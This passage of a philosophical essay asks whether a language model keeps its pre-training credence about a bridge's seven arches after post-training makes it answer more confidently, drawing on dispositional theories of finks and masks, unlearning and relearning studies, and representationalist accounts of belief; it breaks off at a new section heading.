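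C. B. Martin published a counterexample in 1994, in which a live wire is connected to a machine that detects contact with a conductor and instantly makes the wire dead. Until something touches it, the wire has the disposition to conduct electricity on contact, but the conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" is false. The machine can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live on contact, so that the conditional is true although the wire lacks the disposition. Martin called the machine an electro-fink, and philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes or supplies a disposition at the moment of the test.

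Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described another kind of interference, which Johnston called a "mask" and Bird an "antidote". Packing material leaves a glass as brittle as before but interrupts the process that leads from a blow to breaking. An antidote interrupts the action of a poison in the same way. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, illustrate the difference between finks and masks with a household fire hot enough to burn the building down. A sprinkler that douses the fire is a fink, because the fire loses its power to spread. Steel plates that drop around the fireplace are a mask, because the fire burns as fiercely as before but cannot reach the house. Masks matter more than finks for language models, because asking a model a question does not change its weights and so does not remove a disposition that rests on them.

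*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) keeps the conditional but adds the supposition that the thing retains the intrinsic property underlying its disposition. A property is intrinsic if an exact duplicate of the thing would also have it, whatever the surroundings. A fragile glass, for example, has some intrinsic property, such as its molecular structure, that would join with a blow to cause breaking. For Lewis, a thing is disposed to respond to s with r if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r. B must include every intrinsic property of the thing that would help cause r.

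In Lewis's example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass and will cast a toughening spell the instant anything hits it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is a perfect duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile. The repaired analysis correctly counts the glass as fragile, since it would break if it were struck and kept its structure through the blow.

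But the repair does not obviously help with masks. A packed glass keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break. Lewis would put the absence of interference into the description of the stimulus, so that a poison is a substance that kills anyone who swallows it without its antidote. One can say that the poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it and the antidote masks this disposition, or that it is disposed only to kill those who swallow it without the antidote. Lewis suspected that these were just two ways of describing the same facts. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed instead that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the possible cases of striking. The packed glass meets this condition because most of those cases involve no packing. This version suits language models fairly well, since a researcher can vary the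 prompt and count how often the response occurs, although what proportion is suitable depends on the context.

Ordinary judgements about belief also depend on where the obstacle is. On Schwitzgebel's account, Joe can still believe he has beer if he keeps silent about it because mentioning it would set off a bomb. But if Joe denies having any, and no outside pressure, lie or misunderstanding explains the denial, it is natural to conclude that he doesn't realise it is there.

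### When the mask is inside the thing

Post-training changes the network's weights, which any exact duplicate of the network would share. So if anything masks the old credence, the mask is intrinsic to the network. Philosophers disagree about whether intrinsic masks are possible, and they disagree about intrinsic finks for much the same reasons.

Handfield and Bird argue that they are not. Suppose the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance so that any blow will make it lose its brittle structure. The glass still has that structure, but it seems right to say that it is no longer fragile. In their other example, Joon's body does not produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, so he adds some to his milk. He is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme is an antidote. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and hardly anyone would say that he is also lactose intolerant but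 has a built-in antidote.

Sungho Choi adds that intrinsic masks would commit us to absurd dispositions, an argument Kittle (2015) recounts in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes other metals rust, and only the protective layer of oxide that quickly forms on its surface prevents it from rusting. Someone who believes in intrinsic masks apparently has to say that aluminium is disposed to rust and, by the same reasoning, that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky.

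On the other side, Randolph Clarke recalls a childhood game of American football in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He thinks he was able to score and that his own tendency to drop the ball masked that ability. Lauren Ashwell's example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin, which people can swallow safely while the skin is whole. The berry is already poisonous before it is peeled. If Clarke and Ashwell are right, a learned habit of firmness could mask a credence of 0.7 that the same network still has, whereas if Choi, Handfield and Bird are right, the habit replaces the credence.

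Handfield and Bird's main target is a theory about following rules, but their objection also applies to credences. Martin and John Heil held that someone who means addition by "plus" has a disposition to give correct sums, which poor memory or distraction sometimes blocks. Suppose Saul adds 189 and 277 and answers 456, when the right answer is 466. Martin and Heil can say that he was disposed to answer 466 and that a lapse blocked the disposition. Handfield and Bird reply that a poor memory is a lasting feature of Saul himself, so he lacks the disposition. If we grant it to him anyway, we must also grant that he is disposed to answer 456. We then face what they call the privileging problem, which is to explain why only one of the two dispositions determines what he means by "plus".

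A post-trained model with an intrinsic mask would be disposed to put 0.7 on the seven arches and also to put 0.89 on them. Lewis thought a thing could have opposite dispositions at once without contradiction, but that does not settle which one is the model's credence. Handfield and Bird suggest that evolution might single out the right disposition in people. Training is the nearest equivalent for a model, but it does not help much here because the original training selected for 0.7 and post-training for 0.89.

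Michael Fara offers a compromise on which intrinsic masks are possible only if they are temporary. A glass of milk may briefly mask someone's disposition to get a stomach ache from lemons, whereas an operation on the digestive tract would remove the disposition. Post-training lasts until someone trains the model again, so by this standard it would remove a disposition, as the operation does. But being temporary is not enough to make something a mask. Choi imagines a brick that keeps switching between a rectangular and a spherical shape. It is not disposed to roll while it is rectangular, however briefly that lasts.

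Kittle suggests that some of these disputes come from incomplete descriptions. A metallurgist, Ally, sorts metal rods by whether they break when she drops them at 10 to 20 kelvin. Even the rods that break would have survived a fall in her kitchen. Wherever such a rod is, it has the disposition to break when dropped in extreme cold and lacks the disposition to break when dropped at room temperature, so no disposition is being masked. Similarly, one network can have both the disposition to put 0.7 on seven arches when continuing a guidebook and the separate disposition to put 0.89 on them when answering a user. This may well be the most accurate description of a model whose answers vary with the format, but accepting it means giving up the idea that 0.7 is the model's underlying credence even when it tells users 0.89.

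### A prompt, an adapter and new weights

A more practical approach to the dispute is to ask what would happen if someone removed the supposed mask. In *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, Tugby (2016) imagines a robot called Batfink, which carries enough charge to electrocute anyone who touches it. A built-in module disconnects the battery at the moment of contact. Without the module, touching the robot would be fatal. Detaching the module adds nothing to the robot, and Tugby argues that a mere absence cannot give a thing a new power, so the robot must have had the disposition to electrocute all along.

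Tugby draws two conditions from the case, and an object that meets both has an intrinsically blocked disposition. The first is that the object has a part that we would ordinarily take to confer the disposition. The second is that someone could physically remove the blocker without making any other positive change to the object. Aluminium fails the second condition, because the only way to stop it from forming its protective layer is to turn it into something else, such as an alloy. It is like a knife-shaped piece of butter, which has no hidden ability to cut wood even though it could cut wood if it turned to steel.

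The premise about absences is debatable. Lewis was willing to count negative properties among the causes of what a thing does, since they make a difference. But he also accepted that a thing can have a disposition that its own nature would remove when tested, so rejecting the premise does not by itself support Choi. Either way, the removal test is useful because it gives different results for different ways of making a model say 0.89.

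Suppose first that the developers leave the weights alone and put an instruction to sound sure at the start of every conversation. If they delete it, the model goes back to 0.7. The network was the same throughout, so the deletion uncovered an old disposition. The instruction is as external to the network as padding is to a glass, so opponents of intrinsic masks do not object to this case. But whether the disposition is present depends on which thing one is describing. Handfield and Bird note that a large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but that the pile together with its boron rods and a working fail-safe mechanism is not. Similarly, the network still has the credence of 0.7, but the product that users talk to, which includes the instruction, does not.

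Instructions can also make a model appear to have a credence that it lacks. An iron pot with a grenade attached would break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, a model that reports 0.7 because the prompt tells it to may not have a credence of 0.7.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay frozen. A layer with original weights W and adapter contribution A computes with W + A, and removing the adapter leaves exactly W. Both of Tugby's conditions hold, since the original network is a part that would ordinarily confer the credence of 0.7, and removing the adapter changes nothing else. Handfield and Bird would say that only the original network has the credence, not the combination, as with the uranium. The two sides agree about everything that will happen and disagree only about whether the combination also has the credence.

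However, developers can merge an adapter into a model by computing W + A once and storing the sum. Apart from rounding errors, the merged model responds to every prompt just as the unmerged one did, but it no longer has a separate adapter to remove. By Tugby's test, the credence was masked before the merger, but afterwards there is no clear case for calling it masked. This is awkward for a superficialist, because whether a computer stores W and A separately or as a sum is not a surface fact, so the two models should have the same credences. It seems better to deny the masked credence to both models than to grant it to both, because one can write any set of weights as a sum in countless ways.

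Full post-training changes the original weights directly. If D is the total change, the new weights are W + D, and anyone who has kept a copy of the base model can compute D and subtract it to get the base model back. But the same arithmetic works for any two networks of the same shape. Subtracting the right numbers from the model that other developers trained from scratch would also yield the base model, even though the from-scratch model never had a credence of 0.7. Subtracting the whole difference therefore replaces one network with another rather than unblocking a disposition the first network already had.

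A more selective subtraction might do better. Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a finished model, sometimes train the model further on the material it should forget, measure how the weights change, and subtract that change from the original weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examines this method and five others. The six methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model broadly. Where the knowledge was recoverable, emphasising keywords in the prompt could revive it. This recovery favours masks, because information that comes back while the weights stay fixed must have been in them already. The broad damage suggests that a piece of knowledge does not usually come out of a network as cleanly as Batfink's module comes off the robot.

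### Restoring the old answer by training

Briefly retraining the model to see whether its credence of 0.7 comes back is, in its simplest form, far too easy a test of whether that credence survived a full change of weights. A little training could also make the model assign 0.2 to there having been seven arches, or insist that there were nine, and nobody would conclude that it had believed this all along.

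The cost of retraining is more informative. In the nineteenth century Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it originally, which psychologists call savings. To apply this to the bridge, let R be the number of training examples that bring the post-trained model back to 0.7, and let L be the number that teach 0.7 to a comparable model that never had it. Then:

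savings = 1 − R/L

If the post-trained model needs 20 examples and the from-scratch model needs 100, the savings are 80%, and some of the old credence probably remains. If both need 100, the retraining has only taught the model a new answer.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoids triviality without a comparison model. Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on other such facts that nobody could guess from the first group. For information from the models' original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Since the retraining data did not contain the tested facts, the models had evidently kept most of the information, and unlearning had made it harder to access.

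A degree of confidence is harder to test in this way than a fact. Retraining the post-trained model to be less firm about other statements might lower its 0.89 to 0.7, but it might do the same to the from-scratch model, because a general flattening of the probabilities would be enough to lower either one, as the earlier arithmetic with temperature shows. A better test would use two statements to which both assistants now give 0.89 but to which the base model gave 0.7 and 0.8. If retraining on other statements made the two probabilities differ again in the post-trained model only, that would be good evidence that a trace of the old credences remained.

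Measured savings depend heavily on the choice of comparison model. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models on game records but withheld the training signal for replies to check, so the replies stayed in the text but the models weren't trained to predict them. When the researchers restored the signal, the models learned to answer check legally with at most 0.10 to 0.78% of the tokens that an untrained network needed. (The figure is 3.1 to 7.5% counting some preparatory steps that contained none of the withheld moves.) By the formula above, that looks like savings of over 90%, even though the models had never been trained on the skill. They had picked up much of it from the rest of chess. A scrambled version of the rule, which was just as hard for an untrained network, took them 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens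 as the real one.

The comparison should be with an equally capable model that never learned the item, not an untrained one. Marosi and Antal found that a model needed less training to learn a withheld skill as it progressed on the rest of its data, in both web text and chess. A less capable comparison model would therefore exaggerate the savings. The test is also less informative when all the models learn very quickly. In the board game Othello, models that had never practised one particular rule learned it in about eight training steps, and teaching a model a single number about a bridge might be just as quick.

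The form of the retraining data can also distort the result. In one experiment in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), about 24 training steps almost fully restored removed information when the new texts had similar syntax to the removed ones. Texts that resembled the test questions had a much weaker effect. A fair test of the bridge would therefore use the same texts for both models, preferably in several styles.

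Even real savings in relearning do not show that the old disposition survives. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models in one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to simulate international adoption. After a switch from German to French, accuracy in German fell to 25.9%, about the same as with scrambled input. Yet models that had been switched relearned their first language 14% faster than models with no earlier exposure learned it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned the language. The traces lay mainly in those layers, which process sound at a level below individual speech sounds. The models had kept something useful for learning German, but it would be odd to say that they were still disposed to transcribe it. A post-trained model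 might likewise relearn a credence of 0.7 quickly because it has kept some general information about medieval bridges.

Measuring savings in relearning is therefore better for ruling out a masked credence than for establishing one. If an intact disposition to put 0.7 on the seven arches were blocked, we would expect it to return faster than a comparable model could learn it. If both models needed the same amount of training, that would count against masking.

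### The bridge with masks allowed

Masking allows an exception to the verdict that a change in the whole pattern ends the old credence. The best evidence for such an exception would come from prompts, because prompting doesn't change the weights. Suppose the model puts 0.7 on "seven" when it continues the unfinished page of the old guidebook, and 0.7 on "six" when a similar page stops before giving the number of piers. Part of the old pattern then exists in the present network. On Kittle's approach, the model has a disposition that belongs to texts of that kind, while Clarke and Ashwell could say that the model has a credence of 0.7, which the question-and-answer format masks.

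The more modest description seems better for an assistant. It does almost everything in conversation, where it says 0.89, bets at 0.89 and reasons from 0.89. A credence that appears only in unfinished guidebooks is a small remnant of the original pattern. The verdict would be different if the firmness disappeared whenever the model had something at stake, because the old pattern would then cover many of the cases that matter.

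If no prompt brings the 0.7 back and only further training does, the dispositionalist should say that credence is gone, however little training it takes. Someone who learns Spanish unusually fast because they heard it as a baby does not already speak Spanish. Likewise, if the assistant and the from-scratch model respond alike to every prompt, they now have the same credence in the seven arches, even if one would reach 0.7 with less training.

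A defender of intrinsic masks could still insist that the model retains its old credence behind a mask that no prompt can remove. To show that this is more than a possibility, they would have to identify what in the network gives the model the 0.7 credence and what blocks it. That evidence would concern the network's internal states, so a superficialist cannot use it to settle what the model believes.

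## Credence as an internal state with a functional role

Representationalists hold that to believe p is to have a mental representation with the content p, ready for use in reasoning. A credence adds a strength to the content. On this view, evidence about a network's internal states matters most, though a superficialist has to set it aside.

The presence version requires only that the model still has a state with the same content and strength after post-training, here a credence of 0.7 in the seven arches. The role version also requires that state to function as a belief, so testing it involves finding out what produces the state and what the state affects. A complete record of the model's answers and bets might not settle either question.

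### The belief box

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, thinks about other things for several days, and then mentions the fact while watching a video about molluscs. According to representationalists, the reading left a representation in Kai's memory, the video prompted Kai to recall it, and the representation helped cause the remark.

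Jerry Fodor thought that such representations are sentences in a language of thought, an inner code that the mind handles much as a computer handles machine language. A robot might store a sentence in its own code meaning that water is H2O, and retrieve it when someone asks about water. But the robot could also use a sentence with the same content to wonder or to hope. Fodor and others therefore speak of a "belief box". A person believes p if a sentence meaning p is in the belief box, and desires p if it is in the desire box. The box is a metaphor, not a place in the head, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science it marks only the difference in function between believing a claim and, for example, supposing or imagining it.

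The same distinction applies to language models. While a model continues the unfinished guidebook page, it may represent how sure the page's author is about the arches. That state could have the right content and a strength of 0.7 without being the model's own credence.

### Causes and effects

Functionalism is the usual account of what puts a representation in the belief box. Functionalists hold that a mental state belongs to a type because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes. A hard drive can be steel or plastic, magnetic or optical, as long as it stores and returns data when the computer prompts it. Applied to a credence in the seven arches, the role looks roughly like this:

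- documents about the bridge raise or lower it;
- changes in related credences, such as the one about six piers, raise or lower it too;
- together with a goal, it determines how much the model will stake on the arches;
- when the model aims to report accurately, it produces an answer of matching confidence.

The first two items are backward-looking, because they concern what produces the state, and the last two are forward-looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one can see a dispositionalist as a functionalist who thinks only the forward-looking half defines belief. On this view, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge because he is disposed to say so and to fetch one, however he formed the belief. Gilbert Ryle is an exception, because he did not think that dispositions cause the behaviour that manifests them. The two views are close in other ways. Schlosser (2020)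 argues in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* that behaviourists can use functionalists' method of defining mental terms without circularity, provided they may refer to whatever underlies a disposition.

Post-training raised the model's credence from 0.7 to 0.89 because raters preferred firm answers, not because of any evidence. The 0.89 can still be a credence, because the backward-looking half of the role concerns typical causes, and a state with an unusual origin can be a belief if evidence can now change it. If the 0.89 rises and falls appropriately when a prompt includes new documents about the bridge, it has the backward-looking half of the role as well.

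### The argument from explanation

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum's 2018 case against dispositionalism begins with causation. Fragility alone does not break a glass, because something also has to hit it. Likewise, a disposition to act needs a mental event to trigger it, and they think the natural candidate is the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist might answer that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if this is a brain state, the explanation will not generalise, because no one kind of brain state goes with a given belief. If it is a psychological state, it is presumably a representation. Dispositionalists also cannot easily deny that beliefs cause anything, since they allow beliefs to serve as premises in inference, which is a causal process.

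Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, compares this to insisting that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E". Something inside extraverts does explain their behaviour, but we need not define extraversion by it. This is a good reply about definitions, but there is still reason to look inside a network, because two networks that both answer 0.89 for different reasons may respond differently to further training.

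Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's second argument uses a 1956 card-sorting experiment. People who had to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. A representationalist can say that the second group's belief about the task contained negations, so they had to recognise a spade as a spade and then convert that into "not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositionalist can only say that one belief is a disposition to sort quickly and the other a disposition to sort slowly, which restates the result.

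In his lecture slides *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, Ludwig asks whether data like these show that beliefs are representations or only that representations are part of the mechanism behind beliefs. The weaker conclusion seems safer, because the two groups differ in their dispositions. A dispositionalist can therefore agree that they have different beliefs and leave the explanation to psychology.

A third argument depends on the difference between storage and access. Someone who is slowly forgetting an acquaintance's name may fail to recall it but still pick it out from a list. The name is still stored, but one way of reaching it has failed. Access comes in degrees, depending on how many processes can reach a representation, how easily, under how many conditions, and with how much effect on behaviour. If the post-trained model gives "seven" a probability of 0.7 on the guidebook page and nowhere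 else, a representationalist can say that the old estimate is intact but almost inaccessible. A dispositionalist could describe the same facts as the loss of many dispositions and the survival of one, but would have no reason to expect that one to survive.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are psychofunctionalists, who think that science rather than common sense determines the role of a belief. It is common sense that people act on their beliefs. According to the research they cite, people also believe claims automatically on first hearing them, become surer of a claim just by thinking about it, and feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs, which is the basis of the theory of cognitive dissonance. On their view, the role of belief is the role given by the psychological laws behind these findings.

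If applied strictly, the common-sense role would exclude most language models for reasons unrelated to post-training. A model's weights stay fixed between training runs, so thinking about the bridge in one conversation cannot make the model surer in the next. It seems more sensible to study language models, find the laws that govern their belief-like states, and define the role from those laws. That research is still at an early stage, so for now we have to use the common-sense role and correct it where experiments show how.

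### A record that nothing reads

Suppose an engineer writes the base model's estimates, including the 0.7 for the seven arches, into a block of the post-trained model's weights that no computation uses. The model reasons and answers exactly as before. But an investigator who knew the format could read off the content and strength of each estimate, so on the presence version, the credence has survived. If the developers had kept the same list in a separate file, nobody would say that the model had beliefs because of that file. Storing the list in unused weights instead should not change this.

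Most representationalists accept that a representation must be ready for use to count as a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a representation that the believer uses, or is apt to use, in inference and in deciding how to get what they want. Defenders of the presence version might point out that people keep their standing beliefs while asleep, when nothing reads them, but those beliefs still meet this condition. A sleeping person's belief about plaid ties is ready for use when they wake up and go shopping, whereas the engineer's list would stay idle whatever happened.

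"Apt to deploy" describes a disposition, so an internal state's role can be masked just as the whole model's dispositions can. If a later layer cancels the effect of the 0.7 state in every ordinary conversation, the state may have lost its role, or something may be blocking it. This question is easier to investigate than the one about the whole model, because researchers can copy the state into a run without the cancellation and see what it does there.

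The presence version is still useful as a first check, because if no state in the network carries 0.7 for the seven arches, the credence is gone on both versions.

### How much of the role a credence can lose

In the mildest case, post-training changes only the model's statements to users, while the 0.7 state still governs its bets and inferences and still responds to new documents. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues that when people's words and actions conflict, only one can be essential to belief, and rejects the view that speech is the essential one. If that is right, the credence has lost nothing essential. Someone who gives speech priority would have to say that the model now believes its statements to users and that the state behind its bets is something other than belief.

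Suppose the state also loses its influence on bets but continues to take in evidence and adjust other internal estimates. The Zen monk and Strawson's weather watchers suggest that a credence can exist without affecting action, but in their case nothing else guides action in its place. In the model, a second state, with a strength of 0.89, now produces both the reports and the bets. The 0.7 state has the backward-looking half of the role, and the 0.89 state has the forward-looking half. Functionalism gives no rule for dividing a role this way, and calling either state the real credence would be arbitrary.

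Conversely, a 0.7 state might go on setting the bets but stay at 0.7 however many chronicles the prompt contains. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions similar human attitudes, such as religious and political convictions and certain delusions, which guide behaviour but appear to resist evidence. Some philosophers conclude that these are a different kind of state from belief, and others that belief does not require responsiveness to evidence. A third group thinks that these states are responsive to evidence but that something masks this, such as the need to protect one's self-image. A post-trained model has no obvious counterpart to that need, so a state that no document can change looks more like a fixed setting than a credence.

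If the state neither responds to evidence nor affects anything, it is no different from the engineer's list. A reasonable minimum is therefore that some evidence or inference still changes the state, and that the state still changes some inference or decision. Mandelbaum's standard is more lenient. He holds that a person who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it, even after rejecting it as absurd, because the representation is stored and starts to influence their thinking. By that standard, the old 0.7 would survive alongside the 0.89 if it had even a slight influence, and the model would have two conflicting credences about the same bridge.

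### Representing a degree

A sentence is either in the belief box or not, so the picture has no obvious way to represent a credence of 0.7. Giving each sentence a strength is a better solution than writing the number into the sentence, as in "the probability that the bridge had seven arches is 0.7". Writing the number in turns the credence into a belief about a probability, and one can still ask how firmly the believer holds that belief.

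In a network, the natural candidate for the strength of a belief is a magnitude, such as how far the activations move in a certain direction when the model processes the statement. But many magnitudes are not degrees of belief. One might instead measure familiarity, growing with how often the bridge appears in the training text. To represent a credence, the magnitude should rise with evidence that the bridge had seven arches and fall with evidence against it, and do the opposite for the statement that it did not. A larger magnitude should also make later computations rely more on the statement.

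Whether a stored magnitude still represents the same credence after post-training depends on how the rest of the network uses it. Suppose the network stores log-odds, so that the base model's credence of 0.7 appears as log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Post-training leaves this magnitude unchanged, but the last step before the answer now multiplies it by 2.5, giving 2.12, which corresponds to a probability of 0.89. (This is the same change as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4.) If every computation that uses the magnitude first multiplies it by 2.5, the stored 0.85 now represents a probability of 0.89. If only the final answer goes through the multiplication, and the network still combines the estimate with others as it would combine a probability of 0.7, the magnitude still represents 0.7.

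This is another problem for the presence version. Even after researchers identify a content and a magnitude, they can't tell what degree of belief the magnitude stands for without studying how the network uses it. The only alternative is to set the scale from the model's history. For example, a magnitude of 0.85 could count as a credence of 0.7 because about 70% of the statements to which the base model gave that magnitude were true.

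### Whether a network stores separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that if the mind is a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs. They held that everyday psychology is committed to propositional modularity, defined in a passage quoted in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* as the view that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have an interpretable content and play a causal role. We assume, for example, that someone can lose one belief and keep the rest, and that one belief can cause an action while another that would also have justified it plays no part. In the networks they had in mind, all the connection weights together encode all the information. No weight or group of weights is specific to one proposition, so it makes no sense to ask which stored item caused a particular answer.

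Large language models have the same basic feature, and some unlearning methods cause broad damage, as one would expect if a model's weights mix many pieces of knowledge. But the argument is weaker for activations than for weights. While a model processes a statement about the bridge, a distinct temporary pattern of activations may represent that statement, even if the same weights also produce thousands of other patterns.

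Human memory may work in a similar way. In *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, Frise (2018) draws on cognitive psychology to argue that memory does not store the representations that stored beliefs would require. On that view, if believing p requires a special relation to a representation of p, nobody has stored beliefs. A representationalist can respond that a standing belief consists in the ability to produce the representation when it is relevant.

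The model may therefore have a process that produces a state with a strength of 0.7 whenever the arches come up, rather than a stored 0.7, and post-training could preserve that process. The role version allows for this, as long as the state plays the functional role of a credence once the process has produced it.

### Schwitzgebel's problems for representationalism

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, attributes four commitments to the strong representationalism of Fodor and Mandelbaum. On this view, believing p normally requires a representation of p in the mind (Presence), and that representation is either fully present or absent (Discreteness). Rational action and inference arise from causal interactions among such representations (Kinematics), and each instance arises from specific representations rather than closely related ones (Specificity).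 Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises three problems for these commitments, beginning with causal specification.

Cynthia gets up from the couch to get a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and so on. If such descriptions can vary in nine respects, with ten options for each, there are a billion of them. Given Kinematics and Specificity, exactly one of these representations, or some exact set of them, made her stand up. Schwitzgebel finds this absurd, since it would be silly to scan her brain and conclude that she went to the fridge because of the Lucky Lager belief and not the beer belief.

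One reply is that Cynthia has a single map-like representation from which all these descriptions follow. A drawing of the bridge with seven arches also shows six piers and more than five arches, without storing each fact as a separate sentence. Schwitzgebel answers that too much follows from a rich map. Any map that contains a triangle implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who has never studied geometry doesn't believe that. A huge map also wouldn't fit into working memory, and if only part of it is active, we again have to ask which part. The point about working memory is weaker for language models, which can carry thousands of numbers per token from layer to layer.

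The problem of tacit belief is that people have more beliefs than they can store separately. Cynthia, for example, believes that her fridge contains fewer than 100 beers, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Representationalists therefore distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit beliefs, which it can quickly derive from them. But people can also quickly derive things they don't already believe. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly derive that 112 is not divisible by 3, yet few people believed this before adding the digits. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that experiments could distinguish stored from derived beliefs, since people should normally judge a stored claim faster than one they have to infer. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate such delays from the time it takes to process the words.

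The bridge example is similarly ambiguous, because the post-trained model might store its internal estimate of 0.7 for six piers or compute it afresh from its estimate for the arches. Researchers could look for the layer at which each estimate first appears, and check whether changing the estimate for the arches changes the one for the piers. Response times would not distinguish these cases, because a standard language model puts every token through the same number of layers.

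The third problem is indiscrete belief. Schwitzgebel once knew the last name of a college roommate's best friend. At first he recalled it easily, later he needed a list of names to prompt him, and eventually he forgot it. Discreteness implies that he lost the belief at a particular moment, but there was no such moment. The distinction between storage and access partly answers this problem, because access can fade gradually while the representation stays. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, add that people store beliefs in diverse formats, which allows representationalists to say more about mixed cases than the picture of a single box suggests. But if the representation itself eventually disappears, representationalists must either say when it does or give up Discreteness.

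Credences can survive without Discreteness. A state's effect on a model's bets and inferences can shrink by degrees, and on the role version the credence can then partly persist, much as it does on a dispositionalist view. Neither version needs Specificity, since a state that represents the whole bridge can carry a credence about its arches. But both need a form of Presence, and the role version also needs a form of Kinematics.

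Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) poses a dilemma for representationalists that applies even to this weaker position. If they say that a system has a stored representation of p whenever it has the dispositions of a believer, they are dispositionalists using misleading vocabulary. If they commit to a specific architecture, they may turn out to be wrong about it. The role version takes the second option, with a modest risk of being wrong. It requires a state that researchers can locate, and altering that state must change reports, bets and inferences together. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed conditions along these lines for language models. The role version implies that a model without such a state has no credence.

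Searching for such an internal state is much more practical in a network than in a brain. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel imagines scientists announcing that they have found the structure a person has when they believe their daughter is at school, and promises to abandon dispositionalism if this happens. By 2022 he was more cautious, saying that such a discovery would weaken the case for superficialism but perhaps not destroy it.

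### Two models with the same answers

The base model has a credence of 0.7 on both versions if its answer comes from an internal state that carries that strength and plays the functional role of a credence. Whether the post-trained model still has that credence depends on how it arrives at 0.89. If its reports, bets and stated inferences have all changed to match the new figure, the old credence is gone on the dispositional criterion, but at least three internal arrangements could produce this behaviour.

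| What happens inside the post-trained model | Presence version | Role version |
|---|---|---|
| The old state now has a strength of 0.89, and no trace of 0.7 remains | Gone | Gone |
| A state with strength 0.7 remains, but nothing uses it | Survives | Gone |
| A state with strength 0.7 still takes in evidence and feeds internal inference, and a final step exaggerates every output | Survives | Survives |

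The model that other developers trained from scratch never had a credence of 0.7, so it has no surviving credence of 0.7 on either version. Under the first arrangement, it probably believes the same thing about the bridge as the post-trained model. Under the third, the two models give the same answers but have different credences.

Suppose a user supplies a chronicle whose contents are twice as likely if the bridge had seven arches as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, this doubles the odds, which adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds. The post-trained model starts from 0.7, updates correctly to 0.82, and then exaggerates:

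log-odds(report) = 2.5 × (0.85 + 0.69) = 3.85

This is a reported probability of 0.98. A correct update from 0.89 would have given only 0.94, so the from-scratch model has to make an error to match. It could do this by giving all evidence 2.5 times its proper weight:

log-odds(report) = 2.12 + 2.5 × 0.69 = 3.85

The same equality holds for a document of any strength. One model is moderately confident and overstates its conclusions, while the other is very confident and overreacts to evidence. An observer who sees only their answers to such prompts cannot tell which is which, but someone able to inspect the states that combine the evidence could.

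A perfect match becomes harder to maintain as the questions become more varied. If a user asks for the probability that the bridge had seven arches and that an unrelated coin landed heads, the post-trained model computes 0.35 internally and reports 0.18. The from-scratch model would otherwise compute and report about 0.45, so it would have to make another compensating error to match. If it matches every answer across enough such questions, it becomes more plausible that it also has an internal state with a strength of 0.7, contrary to the assumption that it never had that credence.

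The two models might also differ because of their histories, even if their internal states had exactly the same causes and effects. In Fred Dretske's theory, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and a learning history can give it that function. Training on documents may have given the post-trained model's state the function of tracking the bridge, while the from-scratch model's state may have acquired the function of tracking another model's answers. Other functionalists hold that only present causes and effects determine content, so they would treat the two states as the same belief. No experiment on the finished models could decide between these views, since the models would respond identically to every intervention.

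## People who hide a belief and people who have learned over one

People, like the two models in the bridge example, can give the same answers for different reasons. At a factory meeting in Moscow in 1937, one worker praises Stalin's purges because he believes in them, and another praises them out of fear and hides his own opinion. An old belief can also persist in someone who isn't hiding anything. An adult who thought as a child that the sun goes round the Earth now sincerely says the opposite, but the childhood idea can still slow the answer. Post-training might resemble either case, and where we should expect an old credence to show up depends on which one it resembles.

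### A private opinion in Moscow

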